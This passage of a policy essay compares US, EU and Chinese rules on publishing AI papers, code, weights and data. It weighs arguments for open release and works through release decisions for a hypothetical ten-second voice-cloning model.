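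Another theory is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An article in Just Security argues that today's best models can probably produce technical information that export law restricts, and that the problem remains whatever governments do about weights. However, the June letter named the models rather than any particular kind of answer.

### Published technology and open weights

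American export law generally exempts technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. The exemption, which protects scientific exchange and free speech, covers published papers, open-source code and model weights posted on a public website. Companies can publish these, and foreigners can download them, without a licence.

The exclusion doesn't cover some encryption software, which remains controlled after publication. It also doesn't cover files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make key parts of a gun, even if they are already online. The gun rule distinguishes ready-to-use files from general descriptions. A rule for AI models could similarly distinguish weights from papers, but Commerce has no such rule.

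In January 2025, under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, puts the threshold for models at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's. The rule exempted published weights and did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or accompanying code.

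According to the National Law Review, the controls also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. A series of open releases could therefore have kept raising the threshold.

The exemption also gave developers a reason to publish their weights. They needed a licence to send powerful weights privately to customers in many countries, but not to post the same weights publicly. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that countries facing the controls could use open-source development to get around them. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and American export law has had no special category for model weights since.

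Restricting publication itself would raise constitutional objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to classify because people can't read them the way they read code. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

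### What controls can reach after publication

Once a model's weights are public, a government can still control the hardware needed to run them. On 15 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced American chips, meant to stop people from getting around existing limits by renting computers in third countries. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

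Such controls have more effect on models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro than on models that fit on a home computer. Even for large models, the controls won't stop an attacker who rents processors in a permitted country under a false name.

Governments can also act against the companies that host or develop open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2026 that sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over copying. Sanctions could make future models harder to get or less profitable to publish, but they wouldn't affect existing copies.

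Ordinary criminal law applies whichever model an attacker uses. Under the June order, prosecutors are to give priority to hacking and fraud committed with AI. But prosecution depends on finding the attacker, which is harder when the attacker uses a private copy of the model.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned and 26 would need a licence. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems.

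AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft AI export rules would apply to installing a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not to letting foreigners use one through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process.

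Under the last two provisions, a company could share a published method freely but would apparently need permission to release a restricted method it had never published. That would give the Chinese government a chance to stop an open release beforehand, which American export law does not. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry called the revision routine. The choice of technologies suggests that protecting state secrets and China's technical lead matters at least as much as preventing misuse.

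The new list was still a draft at the end of October, but exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The requirement did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November.

China regulates hosted services within the country more closely. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in China is responsible for what the AI produces, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. The measures exclude research that doesn't serve the Chinese public.

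### The three systems by component

Laws on data have mostly developed separately from laws on models. Since April 2025, the United States has restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' personal data, including human genetic data, to China and a few other countries. China's 2021 Data Security Law provides for security reviews before companies send "important data" abroad.

| Component | European Union | United States | China |
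|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | No duty under the AI Act | Outside export law once public | Exempt from the draft controls once public |
| Code | Few duties for open-source tools | Outside export law once public, with exceptions such as encryption | Exempt once public; simplified licensing for new open-source exports |
| Weights | Lighter duties if open-source, full duties if the model poses systemic risk | No federal limit on publishing | As for code, with bans for some sensitive models |
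| Data | Providers of general-purpose models publish a summary, not the data | Limits on sending bulk personal data to some countries | Security reviews for exporting important data |
| Hosted access | Full duties for general-purpose models | Voluntary testing; Commerce claimed power to require a licence | Outside the draft export controls; registration for many public services |

The rules behind these entries differ in age and legal force.

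| Rule | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, with the open-source exemption | 2 August 2025 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US exclusion for published technology | Decades old | In force |
| US controls on closed weights | 13 January 2025 | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| US limits on transfers of bulk personal data | April 2025 | In force |
| US order on voluntary testing | 2 June 2026 | In force; details secret |
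| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 15 November 2026 | Issued as an interim final rule |
| Chinese Data Security Law | September 2021 | In force |
| Chinese measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | In force |
| Chinese controls on 23 AI technologies | 16 October 2026 | Draft at the end of October; advance registration in force |

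### Where legal lines match the risk

All three legal systems leave papers almost entirely unregulated. The evidence supports this more for papers on large models, which few attackers can afford to rebuild, than for papers that give cheap recipes, such as DeepSeek's, for improving public weights.

The EU's exemption for open models ends when a model poses systemic risk. This also matches the level of danger, since the most capable open models most need testing before release. China's draft separates installing a model abroad from using it remotely, which is close to the distinction between giving up control of a model and keeping it.

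American restrictions in 2026 matched the risk poorly. In June the government forced the withdrawal of two hosted models that Anthropic still controlled. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched one of them, Mythos 5, in AISI's hacking tests, and American export law treated Kimi as published technology. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic could switch off its whole service at once. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a hosted model may be even harder to regulate than software, which is true when the aim is to block only selected users.

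Licence terms are also a poor guide to how dangerous a release is. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that publishes weights for noncommercial use only loses the EU exemption it could claim if it allowed every use. This distinction serves the Act's aim of rewarding openness, but it has no bearing on misuse.

Thresholds based on computing power miss small specialised models. Training Evo 2, the DNA model, took too little computing to reach either the EU threshold or the old American one. It probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act either, because the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion. The American limits on genetic data cover human genomes but not viral ones, so none of the rules in the table would stop a developer from publishing a dataset of the viral genomes that Evo 2's makers left out of its training data.

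Ready-made tools also get little legal attention, even though they can help many attackers. Open agent software such as HexStrike is regulated as lightly as any other published code.

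## Arguments for openness and rules for choosing a level

The law leaves most release decisions to developers, who disagree about openness. Anthropic and OpenAI prefer to keep their most advanced models closed, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The division isn't strict, since OpenAI has also published gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

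Supporters of openness argue that the risks are small and that secrecy has dangers of its own, because outsiders can't properly check a closed model and everyone who uses it depends on one company.

### What each benefit requires

No single component provides every benefit of openness, and some benefits don't require publication at all.

| Benefit | What it needs | Can hosted or vetted access provide it? |
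|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model behaves | Hosted access | Yes, if the developer doesn't admit only friendly testers |
| Studying how it works inside | Weights | Partly, through special access for researchers |
| Checking for bias or contamination | Training data | Partly, if auditors can search the data |
| Repeating the developer's work | Code, settings and data | Partly, but everyone else must trust the approved reviewers |
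| Adapting it to a new language | Weights | Partly, through hosted fine-tuning |
| Keeping data private or working offline | Weights and inference code | Only if vetted users can download the model |
| Independence from the supplier | Weights, inference code and permission to keep using them | No |

Safety researchers have a strong case for access to a model's weights. They have to read and alter the model's internal calculations to learn how these produce its answers, and an ordinary API doesn't allow that. Tse and colleagues add that testers with a downloaded copy can attack it with the same tools a criminal would use, so their tests are more realistic.

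Sometimes researchers need only better documentation. One study set out to measure the effect of training a model to follow instructions. The researchers didn't compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether this training was the only difference between them. OpenAI could have clarified this in a few sentences that would have given an attacker almost no help.

Checking for bias or contamination requires access to the training data, as the discovery of illegal images in LAION-5B showed. Replication also requires code and settings. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice-cloning model whose developers published the weights and evaluation code so that others could reproduce their results. Others can use these to repeat the tests, but not the training.

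Privacy requires weights that people can run themselves. A hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and it can keep using the model when its internet connection fails. It doesn't need the training data for either.

Weights also let people adapt a model they couldn't afford to train. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes fine-tuning an existing voice-cloning model to speak Bangla. The original model had an inaudible watermark that identifies synthetic speech, and the Bangla version kept it. Well-meaning users can therefore keep a safeguard when they adapt a model, though a fraudster would have no reason to.

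The total value of these benefits is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier. This count is evidence of activity but doesn't show whether the projects are useful. The paper acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effect of advanced open-weight models.

### Vetted access as a substitute

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) accepts that openness has usually done more good than harm. But it argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers can provide many of the same benefits in safer ways.

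A developer can let approved researchers fine-tune a model through a special API, or pay members of the public to report faults. In an early trial of such payments for ChatGPT, OpenAI offered $20,000 in API credits and received more than 1,500 submissions. OpenAI said that few of them described problems its testers hadn't already found.

People can also benefit from a model without using it. For example, if only a few trusted chemists could run a drug-discovery system that others might use to design poisons, patients everywhere could still take the resulting medicines.

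Seger and colleagues warn that a company offering vetted access may favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Even an honest researcher can ask only the questions that the company's permissions allow, and may not know which permissions to request. Outside reviewers may also need the company's approval to publish, as METR needed OpenAI's for its account of the gpt-oss review. Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide who gets access and how much.

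Such a body would help researchers but not the hospital that wants to keep its records on its own systems. The hospital would need to be vetted and then download the weights, and any user approved to do this could leak them.

### The concentration of power

Some people support openness because they don't want a few unelected companies to control AI. If AI becomes part of most work and public services, and people can access it only through a few providers, those providers will decide who may use it and for what. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion, objected to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

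*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) extends the argument to governments. Most major providers are in a few countries, so restricting open weights makes other countries more dependent on those few. It may also make AI use less visible without reducing the risk much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also discusses the risks, credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure.

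The American directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports this argument, because a business running downloaded weights on its own computers would have been unaffected.

Seger and colleagues reply that openness spreads some kinds of power much better than others. It lets more people use and adapt a model, and it can spread the profits by creating competition. But training the next leading model still takes money and processors that few organisations have. Publishing a model can even strengthen a large developer, which can build outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. Openness also gives the public hardly any say over what the developer builds next.

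Seger and colleagues propose giving people that say through citizens' assemblies, oversight boards chosen by the public, and government regulation. These could influence a developer's decisions, but they wouldn't keep a foreign customer's service running after a government ordered it shut off. The argument about power is therefore strongest as a case for independence from suppliers. That independence is incomplete, because the customer still relies on somebody to publish the next model. It also depends on nobody being able to withdraw open weights, which is the same property that makes them dangerous.

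### Five decision rules

Several groups have proposed ways to decide how much to release. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) suggested reviewing research before publication, as computer-security researchers do when they prove that an attack works but don't publish a ready-to-use version. It left open who should review AI papers and whether it was too early to start reviewing them. It also warned that companies shouldn't cite the risk of misuse to justify secrecy that is really meant to protect their business.

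Seger and colleagues ask developers to compare the risks and benefits of publishing and then look for a safer way to get the same benefits. They also warn that if a developer has to add many safeguards while a model is on its own servers, publishing the weights will probably lead to misuse, because users could remove those safeguards.

Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, offers something more like a reference table in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024). A developer selects a type of model and release, and receives a list of recommended precautions. The guidance mostly leaves the developer to decide how bad a test result must be to stop a release.

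*Beyond the Binary*, written by a Brussels think tank in July 2025 and posted more widely in February 2026, would let developers make an advanced model's weights public only if they provide credible evidence that people can control the risks. If a model is too risky for public release but valuable to science, approved researchers could download it or work with it in a secure environment.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. They set stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and would relax the limits if society were better able to withstand misuse.

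| Rule | What it assesses | Who decides | What changes the release level | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication review (2018) | What could happen if the capability became widely available | Not settled | A high potential for abuse means publishing less, or later | No fixed answer |
| Seger and colleagues | Risks, including those from modified versions; benefits; safer alternatives | The developer, with government oversight when the stakes are high | Severe risks that outweigh the benefits rule out open release until defences improve | Assess the model first, because release is irreversible |
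| Partnership on AI | The type of model and release | The developer | The most advanced models start with restricted access | If the type is unclear, choose the more capable one |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Evidence of safety against particular threats | The developer, using standards from government safety institutes and other experts | Better evidence of safety allows more openness | Keep an advanced model's weights private |
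| Tse and colleagues | The model and its likely modified versions | The developer | Green allows publication, yellow calls for restricted or staged release, and red suspends release | Allow for a wider range of possible risk |

The rules differ most in how they treat missing evidence. Suppose nobody has tested whether a new model helps with a certain kind of attack. *Beyond the Binary* would require the developer of an advanced model to keep the weights private until someone had tested it. Under the 2018 proposal, reviewers could reasonably publish, since the report treated openness as the normal practice and discussed when to make exceptions. Requiring evidence of safety before release prevents more irreversible mistakes, but it also lets a developer keep a harmless model private by never paying for the tests.

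Adoption of these proposals has been uneven. OpenAI reviewed the risks before releasing GPT-2, but *Beyond the Binary* found that, as of July 2025, there was no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI helped with the Partnership on AI guidance, but that doesn't show that they follow it. The European Union has put into law part of the oversight that Seger and colleagues wanted, through its duties for models with systemic risk.

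The clearest case of adoption is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that the company first gave the model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. However, Z.AI helped write the framework and judged its own model. Anthropic, a competitor, still considered GLM-5.3 a major risk.

### A voice cloner that needs ten seconds of audio

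Suppose a laboratory has built a speech model that can clone any voice from a ten-second recording and runs on a laptop. An existing open-weight model needs thirty seconds and sounds a little less natural. The new model's two main parts are a voice encoder, which turns the recording into numbers that describe the voice, and a synthesiser, which uses those numbers to read text aloud in that voice.

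The rules don't give a complete answer for every component. Seger and colleagues, *Beyond the Binary* and Tse and colleagues deal mainly with powerful general-purpose models, so the rules have to be extended to cover a voice cloner. The table shows the range of reasonable results.

| Component | A permissive result | A cautious result | What the difference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and sample clips | Publish | Publish | No difference, since the older model already shows that cloning works |
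| Test results and a detector | Publish | Publish, but keep some detection methods private | Whether attackers would learn more from the detector than defenders |
| Paper and training settings | Publish in full | Leave out how the model manages with ten seconds | Whether others will soon find the method |
| Training code | Publish | Withhold | How much it costs to train a copy |
| Synthesiser weights and inference code, with a set of ready-made voices | Publish | Publish only if testers can't restore cloning | Whether withholding the encoder works |
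| Voice encoder | Publish with safeguards | Give it only to vetted researchers | The baseline and the burden of proof |
| Training recordings | Publish if the speakers agreed | Give them only to vetted researchers | What the speakers agreed to |
| Hosted cloning | Offer it with a statement of consent | Also check that the speaker is present | How many people would lie |
| Packaged application | Publish with a consent check | Offer only a hosted version | Whether users can remove the check |

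The rules mostly lead to the same decision on the first two rows and on offering some kind of hosted service. They differ most on the encoder, because publishing it along with the synthesiser gives everyone the full ability to clone voices.

Partnership on AI lists voice impersonation among its "advanced narrow" models, one category below the frontier. Its guidance would let the laboratory publish after filtering the training data, testing for misuse and adding a watermark, though it acknowledges that users of an open model can run it without the watermark. *Beyond the Binary*, extended to this case, would probably limit the encoder to vetted researchers, since the laboratory can't show that anything would stop a fraudster from using a private copy.

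The 2018 report gave cloning a chosen person's voice as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. But a reviewer who asked today what would happen if that capability became widely available would find that it nearly is. Tse and colleagues' framework has the same difficulty because it takes marginal risk into account, so the voice cloner could fall in the green or yellow zone depending on how much better it is than the existing model.

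Seger and colleagues worry most about extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Telephone fraud probably falls short of that, so their rule wouldn't forbid publication. The laboratory would still have to consider what it hopes to achieve, and a hosted service could satisfy most customers who want to clone their own voices.

"Slightly weaker" can also be misleading. Suppose a gang wants to impersonate 1,000 people, of whom 500 have posted at least thirty seconds of clear speech online and 900 have posted at least ten. The two models might sound nearly the same in a listening test, but the new one would let the gang imitate 400 more people. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the laboratory should compare the models on what fraudsters need as well as on sound quality.

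Withholding only the encoder looks like a good compromise, and developers have tried it. In July 2025 the French laboratory Kyutai released a model that takes its voice from a ten-second sample. To prevent abuse, Kyutai (2025) didn't release the ability to clone voices directly, and supplied hundreds of ready-made voices instead.

This kind of protection can fail. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) examined a different speech model, SupertonicTTS, whose developers had also withheld the encoder. The researchers recovered the numbers that describe a voice using only the published parts, and concluded that withholding the encoder "removed a convenience but not the capability". This doesn't prove that Kyutai's model has the same weakness, but a laboratory that relies on withholding the encoder should ask outsiders to try to recover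 those numbers without it before the release.

Restricting downloads can fail too. Kyutai's smaller Pocket TTS, from January 2026, runs on an ordinary processor, and Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page says that people who run it locally can clone a voice from any audio sample. Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access gate, where it could turn people away, but its licence let people pass the weights on. OpenEnsemble's *Pocket TTS* page then offered a copy so that its users could skip the gate, though it repeated Kyutai's ban on cloning people without consent. A stricter licence might have stopped a law-abiding project from making criminals' work easier, though it wouldn't have stopped the criminals themselves.

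Hosted voice cloning also has gaps in its safeguards. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech system whose developers keep the weights private and require every user to state that the speaker has agreed. For professional clones, the speaker must also read a text live so that the system can compare the voices. Instant clones have no such check, so a fraudster can make one by lying about the speaker's consent. If the hosted version of the ten-second model used the same rules, it would protect people mainly through records and the ability to close accounts.

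The decision rules barely address the consent of people whose voices are in the training recordings. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) describes a speech project whose researchers made their code and non-identifying labels available for public release but gave the cloned audio only to approved, noncommercial researchers. They reasoned that a licence to copy somebody's recording doesn't include permission to clone the person's voice. A laboratory could restrict access to its audio in the same way even if it published the model's weights.

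### When a competitor publishes anyway

If the laboratory withholds the encoder, a competitor could realistically publish an equal model. In March 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Voxtral TTS, a speech model that runs on most modern laptops and adapts easily to new voices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026).

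The same problem affects general-purpose models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A few weeks later, DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps people make weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

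Developers often conclude that they may as well publish, since somebody else soon will. A simple calculation shows what is wrong with this. Let h be the harm that the published weights would add each month, b the benefit they would add each month, and T the number of months until a competitor publishes an equivalent. Then:

net gain from withholding = T × (h − b).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voice cloner would add $1 million of fraud and $600,000 of benefits a month. Withholding it gains the public $4.8 million if the competitor is twelve months behind and $1.2 million if the competitor is three months behind. A closer competitor makes the decision matter less but doesn't reverse it, because withholding prevents less harm and gives up less benefit. If the benefits were larger than the harm, the laboratory should publish however far behind its competitors were.

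Delay is worth more if banks use the time to add a second check before large transfers, and less if the laboratory's version would have a watermark that the competitor's lacks, since honest users might settle on the unmarked model during the delay. The laboratory also has private reasons to publish first, such as attracting customers and staff, which can make it overestimate how close its competitors are.

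Once the competitor has published, withholding the encoder protects few people. The laboratory could then reasonably publish its own, but that would strengthen the case for publishing the next, slightly better model. The calculation also assumes that the competitor's decision doesn't depend on the laboratory's. If each is waiting for the other to act, the first to publish may cause the other's release, which it had assumed would happen anyway.

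A developer that publishes to keep up with competitors can't easily undo the release. Microsoft released the speech model VibeVoice on 25 August 2025 and removed its text-to-speech code by 5 September, after finding that people had used it in ways the company hadn't intended. By then, volunteers had made a backup.

An agreement between developers would help more than one laboratory's restraint. *Beyond the Binary* argues that government safety institutes should set common standards, so that a model too dangerous for one company to publish isn't freely available from another. Common standards could work for the largest general-purpose models, which few companies can train. They would be much harder to apply to a voice cloner small enough to run on a laptop, because many more groups could build one and any of them could refuse to take part.
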